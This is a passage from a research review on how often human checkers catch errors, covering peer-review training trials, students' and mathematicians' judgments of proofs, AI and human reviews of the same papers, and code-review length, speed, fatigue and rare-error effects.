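| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

By the third paper, the trained groups' advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well each group had done at the start. Untrained reviewers found an average of 0.58 more errors in the third paper than in the second, a change more than half the size of the training effect. The third paper may have been easier, or the reviewers may have benefited from practice.

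Editors who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to also rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 2.85 and the untrained group 2.56. The researchers had decided before the trial that a difference of less than 0.4 would be too small to matter to an editor, and this difference was 0.29. About four in five participants in each training group had expected their reviews to improve.

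According to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a review, compared with about 109 for untrained reviewers. That difference is too small to be reliable, so longer working time does not explain any additional errors the trained reviewers found.

After training, the self-taught group remained more willing than the untrained group to recommend rejection, even as its advantage in finding errors became uncertain. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, almost the same gap as on the second. The trained reviewers may have lowered their threshold for rejection, but the trial included no sound papers on which to test this.

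### Do reviewers stop after a fatal flaw?

These figures count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. Greenhalgh had reported three fatal flaws to the *BMJ* and offered to look for more, and argued in the letters by Greenhalgh and Wells that many reviewers would have done the same. In Greenhalgh's view, the journal's staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgment. Schroter and colleagues accepted that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper.

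The propranolol experiment offers a way to test this objection, because Baxt and colleagues reported the errors separately for each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors named | Minor errors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |

The low counts do not seem to be mainly due to reviewers stopping early. A reviewer who recommends rejection can stop early, while one who asks for a revision has good reason to list every error for the authors to fix. Yet the reviewers who rejected the paper named more errors than those who asked for a revision, and they did not skip the minor ones. In the larger *BMJ* trial, too, reviewers who rejected a paper found more errors than those who did not.

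Some reviewers may still have stopped early. People who see more flaws are more likely to reject a paper, so those who rejected this one may have been sharper readers who saw six or seven major errors but named only four. But the table limits how much early stopping can explain. If each of the 117 reviewers who rejected the paper had noticed half of the major errors they did not name, their catch rate would be about 70% instead of 39%, and the average for all reviewers would rise from 34% to 52%. Even if they had noticed every major error, the overall average would be only 70%.

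The other 82 reviewers, two in five of the total, named an average of 27% of the major errors in a paper that they were willing to see published, at least after revision. Early stopping poorly explains why they missed so many. An experimenter could measure its effect on reviewers who reject a paper by asking them to go back and complete their list of errors, as Greenhalgh offered to do.

### Flaws in papers that journals published

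Reviewers have more reason to be thorough with papers that a journal goes on to publish, because their comments can improve the final version. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, studied 93 trial reports published in 2012 by the BMC series of medical journals. These journals use open peer review, so the researchers could compare successive versions of each manuscript with the reviewers' requests. They looked for details required by CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials.

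Of the 93 reports, 38% did not describe how the researchers generated the random sequence, and 54% did not explain how they concealed it from the people enrolling patients. Half did not state whether the study was blinded, that is, whether patients or staff were kept from knowing who was receiving which treatment. A third gave no calculation of how many patients the trial needed.

Reviewers asked for relatively few changes. For example, 32 reports lacked a sample size calculation, but reviewers' requests led to only 15 changes concerning sample size. Even if each of those changes supplied a missing calculation, reviewers dealt with at most about half of the cases. Their requests also led to 27 changes that added or clarified details of randomisation and blinding, and 27 that toned down conclusions to fit the results. But 15 requests did harm by leading authors to add unplanned analyses, which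 increase the risk of mistaking a chance finding for a real one.

The missing details are omissions, the type of error that spreadsheet checkers also overlook most often. The research may still be sound. A trial may have been properly blinded even if its report doesn't mention it, but the reader can't check. Reviewers may also have noticed some of the gaps and thought them too small to mention, so we can't tell from this evidence whether they were poor at detecting gaps or had low standards.

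Published corrections show that other kinds of errors also get through. Houghton cites a count of 314 articles with at least one published erratum in five leading medical journals over twelve months. This count can't be turned into a catch rate, because some of the errors were surely trivial and nobody knows how many others the reviewers caught.

### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Some conferences and journals now also use AI systems as reviewers. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, had AI systems review all 22,977 submissions to the main programme of its 2026 conference. Researchers have mostly judged such systems by whether their scores and verdicts match those of human reviewers, but human verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee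 rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees also weigh how new and interesting a paper is, so not all of this disagreement reflects missed errors.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore examined individual criticisms. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which both the original manuscript and the human reviews were public. They divided each review into single criticisms and had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists with expertise in the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. For each one, they judged in turn:

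1. whether the criticism was correct, meaning that the problem really existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly;
2. if so, whether it concerned something significant;
3. if it was at least marginally significant, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as the best-rated human. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The models tended to go wrong by misunderstanding the customs of a subfield, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerating small problems.

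The comparison favoured the AI models in two ways. The researchers told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made an average of 8.8, so the models could leave out their weaker points. The models also had to quote evidence for every criticism, whereas the human reviewers were writing for an editor and did not know anyone would grade their evidence. But AI models have improved since these three came out, so newer ones might do better.

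These scores measure how good the criticisms were, but not how many of a paper's flaws the reviewers found, because no list of those flaws exists. The overlap between reviewers allows a rough estimate. A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points the first had made, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of them. If two reviewers work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also makes estimates the other's catch rate. On those assumptions, human reviewers found about a quarter of the flaws in these papers, which is close to the results with planted errors.

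The estimate could be too high or too low. Everyone comments on obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes reviewers look better than they are. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, which reduces the overlap and makes them look worse. Many of the points were suggestions or questions, not errors. The result also depends heavily on what counts as the same point. On another of Kim and colleagues' measures, the overlap was 3% between two human reviewers and 21% between two AI reviewers.

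## How reliably do students and mathematicians judge proofs?

Mathematicians reliably reject short proofs that contain a clear mistake, while undergraduates reject only about half of them. But mathematicians disagree with each other about some arguments, and part of that disagreement remains after they have heard the objections.

### Students

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students read four attempts by earlier students to prove that if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The theorem is true, but Selden and Selden judged that only one of the four attempts proves it.

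The shortest attempt, slightly reworded, goes like this:

1. Let n be a whole number with n² = 3x, where x is also a whole number.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Because n² = 3x, n × n = 3x.
4. Therefore 3 divides n.

Steps 2 and 3 only restate step 1. Step 4 is the claim to be proved, and nothing before it explains why it is true. The same four steps with 4 in place of 3 would lead to a false conclusion, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. The theorem holds for 3 because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The author never mentions this, and Selden and Selden call the argument "The Gap".

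Another attempt, "The Converse", starts by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 but then writes n as 3m, which assumes the conclusion. The rest shows, at best, that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is.

| Argument | Correct verdicts at first, out of 8 | Correct verdicts at the end, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Real Thing" (valid) | 5 | 8 |
| "Errors Galore" (flawed) | 4 | 5 |
| "The Gap" (flawed) | 4 | 6 |
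| "The Converse" (flawed) | 2 | 7 |

At first, the students gave 15 correct verdicts out of 32, and Selden and Selden concluded that they would have done about as well by chance. This is a little harsh, because students could initially answer "unsure" and did so nine times. They were right in 15 of the other 23 cases (65%), although with so few verdicts that could easily be luck. They rejected the flawed arguments in 10 of 24 cases at first (42%) and in 18 of 24 at the end (75%).

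The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, never told them whether an argument was a proof but asked questions that kept them thinking. One student first called "The Converse" a proof. After several questions and half a minute of silent concentration, she decided it was not, and by the end she had judged all four arguments correctly. But the questions may have contained hints, and the students also reread the arguments. There was no comparison group that reread them without being questioned, so we can't tell how much the questions helped.

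Most of the errors students pointed out were in the details, such as a misused symbol. Many spent a long time on a garbled line of algebra in "Errors Galore" that didn't affect whether the argument worked. Only two noticed that "The Converse" proved the wrong statement, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Another student liked that argument and found it clearer than the others. Yet when the interviewer asked how they read proofs, the students described a careful, step-by-step procedure.

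People can also judge a proof correctly for a bad reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which Alcock and Weber gave 13 mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six students rejected it, but only two of them had a sound mathematical reason. The catch rate was therefore 46%, or 15% if we count only rejections with a sound reason.

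### Mathematicians on the same arguments

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) showed the same four arguments to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. They added two more, one from calculus and one that claimed to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Participants read each argument on a screen, without a time limit, and then had to judge it valid or invalid.

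| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it, out of 12 | Students who accepted it, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| "Errors Galore" | 0 | 9 |
| "The Converse" | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes | 0 | 8 |
| "The Real Thing" | 7 | 11 |
| "The Gap" | 5 | 4 |
| Calculus | 6 | 11 |

The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. The one about primes, for example, relies on the claim that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The mathematicians rejected these three arguments every time, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54 cases (48%). The mathematicians did not take reliably longer than the students.

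The two groups were much closer on "The Real Thing", which 42% of the mathematicians and 39% of the students rejected. If we treat it as valid, the students rejected a valid argument almost as often as an invalid one (d′ of about 0.2). The mathematicians were far better at telling the two apart, but their false-alarm rate was no lower. However, a single valid argument is weak evidence for a false-alarm rate, and this one is clumsily written.

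Weber had already given Selden and Selden's four arguments to eight mathematicians at an American university. Seven accepted "The Real Thing". Five rejected "The Gap", two accepted it, and one could not decide without knowing more about the course. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) combined the two experiments in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* and found that 14 of the 20 mathematicians accepted "The Real Thing" and 12 rejected "The Gap". The disagreement surprised them because Selden and Selden had chosen short, elementary arguments that were supposed to be obviously valid or invalid.

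Weber's participants also read up to four harder arguments, of the kind that might appear in an advanced undergraduate course. Three were valid, and two of those came from a mathematics journal. Every verdict the participants reached was correct, but four of the eight could not decide whether a step in one of the published proofs was justified. None of the eight did research in number theory, the subject of the arguments, and five had time for only two of the four arguments in the 45 minutes allowed. More of them might have accepted the proof with more time or more expertise in number theory.

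### What line-by-line checking involves

Written proofs leave out many of the reasons why one statement follows from another. For each new statement, a reader therefore has to do three things:

1. notice whether it needs a justification;
2. work out the justification if the author has not given one;
3. judge whether that justification is sound.

In "The Gap", the reader has to notice that step 4 needs a reason, think of the fact about primes, and decide whether it is true and whether the author could reasonably omit it. Alcock and Weber found that most of their students did not work out or check such unstated reasons.

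Weber asked the eight mathematicians to think aloud, and between them they read 225 statements whose validity they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They accepted the remaining 77 after some explicit reasoning. In 15 of these cases they constructed a short proof of the step, in 33 they reasoned informally from the properties of the numbers involved, and in 19 they relied on examples alone. The other ten fitted no category. The mathematicians may have checked some of the 122 silently, because people don't always say what they are thinking.

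One of the published proofs needed the fact that a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. One mathematician proved the hard part with a line of algebra showing that the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw that the remainders alternated between 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and moved on. In seven of the 19 cases, the mathematician saw why the claim held in general by working through an example. In two, a single example was enough to satisfy the mathematician, who may already have been fairly sure.

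Checking examples works well only when a false claim fails often. Anyone who tried 5, 9 and 13 would have found the mistake in the argument about primes, but counterexamples to other false claims are rare. Weber and colleagues mention the claim that 1141n² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive whole number n. This is false, but it holds for every n up to at least 10²⁵, so no checker would find a counterexample by trying small numbers.

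Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements with cameras in the screen, because what people say while reading may differ from what they do. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. This fits Selden and Selden's view that students concentrate on the surface of an argument.

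The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than the students did, 79 times per argument compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers went back to the previous line and then returned. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times where the step between the lines needed a justification than where it did not, compared with five more times for the students.

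Inglis and Alcock conclude that the mathematicians put more effort into finding unstated reasons. That seems plausible, but six of the eight steps in this argument needed a justification, so some of the difference may arise because mathematicians reread more in general. Eye movements can't show whether a reader found the missing reason or judged it correctly. The students also went back more often where a justification was needed, so they may have noticed the gaps but put less effort into filling them.

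Eye-movement recordings conflict with what mathematicians say about skimming. Several of Weber's participants said they skim a whole proof for its structure before checking the details. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. One said afterwards that she normally scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not match. However, these arguments were only a few lines long, and people may read a 40-page paper differently. Weber and colleagues say it is still disputed whether mathematicians skim first.

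### Missed errors and different standards

Two mathematicians may disagree about an argument because one has overlooked a mistake, or because they differ on how much an author has to explain. In the first case, pointing out the mistake should settle the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement over "The Gap" was of the second kind. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that the fact about primes would fill the gap, but they were unsure whether a student on that course could take it for granted. One reasoned that the exercise would be pointless if the class had already learned the fact, so the student should have proved it. Another said the same argument would be fine from a colleague.

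The calculus argument that split Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians six to six is harder to classify. It starts from the standard formula for integrating a power of x:

∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c

The formula fails when k is −1 because its denominator is then zero. The author rewrites the right-hand side as (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant, shows that the fraction approaches ln(x) as k approaches −1, and concludes that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c.

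The conclusion is correct, but one mathematician objected that the author never says how the exponential function and the logarithm are defined. Another thought the argument was probably valid but that a phrase about the properties of e hid many assumptions. The author also assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This is true here but not always, so some readers will expect a justification and others will not.

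Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument for the same formula. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict.

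If these people had merely overlooked a flaw, more of them should have changed their minds, though some may have been reluctant to take back an answer they had just given. Testing a second argument that had an undeniable mistake would have shown how readily mathematicians change a verdict when they have missed something.

Disagreement of this kind seems to be less common for ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed that the typical proofs were valid, but split over one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They considered these two unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) also found that mathematicians broadly agree on how to explain what a proof is, though people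 who agree on this can still disagree about whether a particular author has skipped too much.

The difference matters to experimenters because they need an answer key to measure a catch rate. Everyone who accepts "The Converse" has made a mistake, but a mathematician who accepts "The Gap" may have found the missing reason, confirmed that it is true and decided that the author could leave it out. Selden and Selden's key would count this as a missed error. By that key, Inglis and Alcock's first-year students did better on "The Gap" than the mathematicians, with 78% of students and 58% of mathematicians rejecting it, though it is hard to believe that the students were better judges.

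An experimenter can sometimes fix the answer key by telling checkers which results the author may use without proof. That would probably have settled "The Gap" for most of Weber's mathematicians. Saying whether poor presentation counts would also help, because at least one mathematician in each experiment rejected "The Real Thing" for being badly organised or awkwardly written. If experts still disagree after agreeing on the rules and hearing every objection, there is no correct verdict to score a checker against, so the argument should not count towards a catch rate.

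### What referees of research mathematics check

The arguments in these experiments were far shorter than research papers, for which the evidence comes mainly from mathematicians' accounts of their own work. Greiffenhagen drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. Mathematicians acknowledged that peer review does not guarantee a correct paper but valued it because it "adds a bit of certainty", especially compared with papers that exist only as preprints.

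Weber and colleagues cite two critics of the mathematical literature, Nathanson and Grcar, who observed that referees sometimes check a proof's main ideas but not its details. Both thought this might let errors through. In a survey, 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience were divided on whether a trusted author's name makes them very confident in a proof.

Familiarity with a field may lead some mathematicians to check proofs less closely and others to check them more closely. One of Weber's participants, an analyst, relied on intuition and known examples and counterexamples when reading analysis, but checked every step in less familiar subjects. Another read proofs in combinatorics, their own field, much more carefully and tended to believe published proofs in areas they did not know. All eight participants had refereed papers. If referees differ this much, an editor who receives a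 favourable report can't assume that anyone has checked the proof line by line.

Later readers may not check the details either. In a survey of 118 mathematicians, also described by Weber and colleagues, 72% said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it, and 74% said they sometimes read published proofs to understand them without checking whether they were correct. An error in a detail that the referee skipped could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

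Nobody knows how many such errors there are. In 1972 the mathematician Davis estimated that half of all published proofs contain errors, but his estimate doesn't show how many of those errors affect the result. Mathematicians can accept a theorem while expecting mistakes in its proof. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures, would take more than 10,000 pages to prove in full. Aschbacher wrote in 2005 that he was certain the proof contained undetected errors, but he still considered the theorem proved.

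## Do length, speed, fatigue and rare errors lower the catch rate?

Programmers who review code often follow exact limits on how much to read, how fast and for how long, but the evidence is too weak to support such precision. Observational studies link long texts and fast reading to missed errors, but they can't show that length or speed causes the misses. One experiment found that people were more likely to miss errors that came late in a text. Most of the evidence on fatigue and rare errors comes from other tasks, such as searching images, and may not apply to reading an argument.

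### Length

The best-known limits come from a project at Cisco Systems that ended in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* draws three main recommendations from the data:

- review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time;
- read fewer than 500 lines an hour;
- stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

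Smart Bear Software, which makes the reviewing tool that Cisco used, measured how many errors reviewers found per 1,000 lines. This number dropped sharply when they had more than 200 lines to read. But it is not a catch rate, because nobody knew how many errors the code contained.

Suppose reviewers find five of the ten errors in a 200-line change, or 25 errors per 1,000 lines. If they also find five of the ten errors in an 800-line change that is mostly routine, they find only about 6 per 1,000 lines, although the catch rate is still 50%.

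The same ambiguity appears elsewhere in Smart Bear's data. In about 15% of the reviews, the code's authors had added notes to guide the reviewers, who found hardly any errors. Either the authors had corrected their mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less critical. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and decided that the authors had corrected their mistakes. So it treated a low number of errors per line as a good sign in annotated code but a bad sign in long changes.

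*Modern Code Review*, an online textbook, nevertheless teaches the 400-line limit as an established rule. It also cites a 2025 study in which 66% to 75% of detected errors were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. That figure isn't a catch rate either. If programmers submit most of their code in changes of that size, reviewers will find most of the errors there, even if they miss many.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing reviews that caught a security error with reviews that missed one, so every change contained an error to find. The study covered Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to miss the error when the change involved more directories (folders). This is better evidence that large, scattered changes are harder to check, but such changes may also contain subtler errors.

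Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other programmers review before anyone adds it. The researchers assumed reviewers had missed an error in a file if the next request to change that file included a bug fix. By this measure, reviewers missed an error in more than 60% of files in requests with two or three files, 35% in requests with ten, and more than 59% in requests with over twenty.

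If length alone lowered the catch rate, the smallest requests should have done best. But the measure is crude. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "bug" and "fail" in the programmers' descriptions, and a fix may correct an error that was in the file before the reviewed change. The result also depends on how many errors the programmers made before review, which may differ between small and large requests.

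### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) come closer to measuring a catch rate in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two datasets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers record and review their own work. Review speed was related to the share of errors removed, even after they adjusted for programmers' ability. Programmers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found nearly two thirds of the errors in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

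The total presumably includes only errors that someone eventually found, so the true catch rates may be lower. People checking their own code also know it better than outside reviewers do, but they may see what they meant to write instead of what they wrote.

The programmers set their own pace, so even this study can't show that reading more slowly would help a given person. Controlling for ability accounts for better programmers possibly both reading more slowly and finding more errors, but differences between programs and between individual reviews could still produce the link between slower reading and finding more errors.

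Complicated code takes longer to read and probably contains more errors, so slow reviews would find more errors per line even if the extra time made no difference. Measuring the share of errors found, as Kemerer and Paulk did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because errors in complicated code may be harder or easier to find.

Recording errors also takes time, so a reviewer who finds more of them can take longer overall without reading more slowly. Suppose two people check the same 200 lines, and each needs 40 minutes to read them plus three minutes to write down each error. One finds eight errors and finishes in 64 minutes, or about 188 lines an hour. The other finds three and finishes in 49 minutes, or about 245 lines an hour.

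*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports on 88 code inspections at Lucent Technologies in which inspectors could prepare for as long as they liked. Those who spent longer found somewhat more errors, but the correlation was only 0.26. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their statistical model because long preparation could be a result of finding many errors as well as a cause. The same problem affects the Chromium OS study, where longer reviews caught more security errors. Those reviews may have been longer partly because people spent time discussing and fixing the errors they found.

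A proper test would randomly assign people to read the same text at different speeds. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* comes close, but it tested image searches. It describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, and forcing them to respond more slowly did not help. Looking for an object in a picture is very different from following an argument, though, and a reader needs some minimum time to understand a text. Very fast reading almost certainly causes people to miss errors, which is a concern for trials of AI-written text with short time limits. But there is no good evidence that this starts at 200 or 500 lines an hour.

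### Errors near the end

The effect of an error's position is easier to test, because an experimenter can move the same error from the beginning of a text to the end. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) did this in *First Come First Served* with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a code change spanning five short files, with one seeded error in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants and told nobody to expect errors.

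One error was in a discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other error was a missing instruction in a list of shipping costs, which doubled the price for customers in the UK.

| Error | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
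| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the discount error but not for the shipping error. However, the combined results suggest that position mattered overall. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one of the two errors, 34 found the one in the first file, a split that would be unlikely if position made no difference.

Fregnan and colleagues report that people had 64% lower odds of finding the discount error when it came last. The catch rate fell from 61% to 36%, a smaller drop than 64%, because odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who didn't.

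The five files had fewer than 300 lines in total, so position can matter even in a change within Smart Bear's 400-line limit. Participants also had the first file on screen longer than the last, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Most of them did not think position had affected whether they found the errors.

Participants may have paid less attention as they went on, or had trouble remembering the earlier files. Those who found one error were about as likely as the others to find the second, so participants don't seem to have stopped looking once they had found something, as a referee might after finding a fatal flaw. Fregnan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which working memory was associated with finding errors that involve several parts of a program, but only weakly with finding other kinds. If memory is the problem, long texts may be especially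 hard to check when the reader has to compare distant passages, such as a paper's results and its conclusions.

Data from real projects are less convincing. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after they accounted for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained only tests. Reviewers may have missed more errors in the later files, or there may have been less in those files to comment on.

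Rahman and colleagues looked for errors that reviewers had missed and found that a file's position had only a tiny effect. Their measure rose from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for files in thirtieth place, and its correlation with position was 0.022. Only very large requests have a thirtieth file, so some of this rise may be due to the size of the request.

### Tired readers

Smart Bear calculated the 60-minute limit by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, not by measuring how tired reviewers became. It added that performance in any demanding task is generally known to decline after 60 to 90 minutes.

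Code review provides some direct evidence. *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, a chapter in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010), reports results that Dunsmore published in 2000. Reviewers found about one error every ten minutes at first, but far fewer after 60 to 90 minutes.

Fatigue would explain this, but so would reaching the end of the code. Someone who reads a program once at a steady pace will find errors at a fairly steady rate and then stop finding them. People also tend to find the easiest errors first, so the errors left for a second reading are harder to find. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving people several programs in random order and checking whether they miss more errors in the last one they read.

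Developers say reviewing is tiring. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes one who feels more drained after reading AI-generated code for a few hours than after writing code for twice as long. Such comments are evidence of how the work feels, but they don't measure how many errors tired reviewers miss.

Reviewers may also become less careful over months of similar work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. We can't tell whether the reviewers stopped looking closely or learned which AI-written changes were safe to approve, because we don't know how many errors the code contained.

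Much of what psychologists know about fatigue in checking comes from vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for faint, infrequent signals, such as blips on a radar screen. People usually detect fewer signals the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Some factory inspectors likewise flag fewer faulty items late in a shift.

These results apply only loosely to reading. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the doctor moves on. A written argument also stays in view, so a reader whose attention slips can go back and reread the paragraph.

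But the reader has to notice the lapse first. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among many Ls. Each display stayed on the screen until the person answered. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else.

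When their minds had wandered, people were less accurate, even though they could have looked for longer, and they took longer to decide that a display contained no T. So the time someone spends on a text may be a poor measure of how carefully they read it. The experiment can't show how much people's minds wander when they read a proof, which may hold their attention better than a screen of letters.

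### Rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. When 10% or fewer of the images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security staff also showed the effect.

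The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold for saying they have found something. In signal detection terms, their criterion changes but their ability does not. This is a sensible response if the aim is to make as few wrong judgments as possible.

Suppose a checker has a d′ of 2 and half of the texts are wrong. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes gives a catch rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If only 10% of the texts are wrong, the same threshold produces about 16 mistakes per 100 texts, 14 of them false alarms. Raising the threshold can reduce the total to 7, the minimum, but the catch rate falls to 46%. The lower threshold is therefore better if missing an error does much more harm than raising a false alarm.

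Wolfe and Van Wert tested this explanation in experiments whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). When 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, people raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, they gradually raised and lowered the share of bags with targets over 1,000 trials. People's thresholds for reporting a target shifted with that share, but d′ stayed about the same. People also gave up sooner when targets were rare, so Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people need and how long they keep looking.

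The results of attempts to remove the effect also fit this explanation. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped was adding short periods with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

Dewis and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is mind wandering. Long runs of displays without a target are boring, so people may stop concentrating. In their experiment, targets appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others, and in most of their analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The two explanations call for different remedies, since telling a checker to be more suspicious won't help if the checker is thinking about something else. However, the researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so it is less certain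 that mind wandering caused the misses.

A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game based on airport screening, in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reading works the same way, a referee who often sees statistical mistakes might still miss an unusual one.

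Rarity can also have the opposite effect and lead people to count more things as targets. For example, a referee who seldom sees a serious error might start objecting to trivial ones. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether this effect depends on the feedback people receive.

The closest tests with written material used emails, and their results conflict. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock found that people handled malicious emails less accurately when those emails were rarer. According to the security company Kaspersky, the study tested 33 students, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were malicious.

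Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding by showing groups of people real emails, of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were attempts to steal personal information. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of malicious emails they missed, in their thresholds for calling an email malicious or in their ability to tell malicious emails from safe ones. This doesn't rule out an effect, because a miss rate is hard to measure precisely when only one email in a hundred is malicious. Judging an email also often depends on spotting a suspicious address or link, so we can't infer much from either study about how well people follow an argument.

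No experiment appears to have varied the share of proofs, programs or scientific papers that contain an error and measured how many errors people miss. This gap matters because most experiments on checking use texts with many errors. All the manuscripts in the *BMJ* trial were badly flawed, and at least half of the arguments that Inglis and Alcock showed to mathematicians were invalid. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, people would catch a smaller share of errors when only one text in fifty is wrong.

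## Do checklists, training and clearer structure raise the catch rate?

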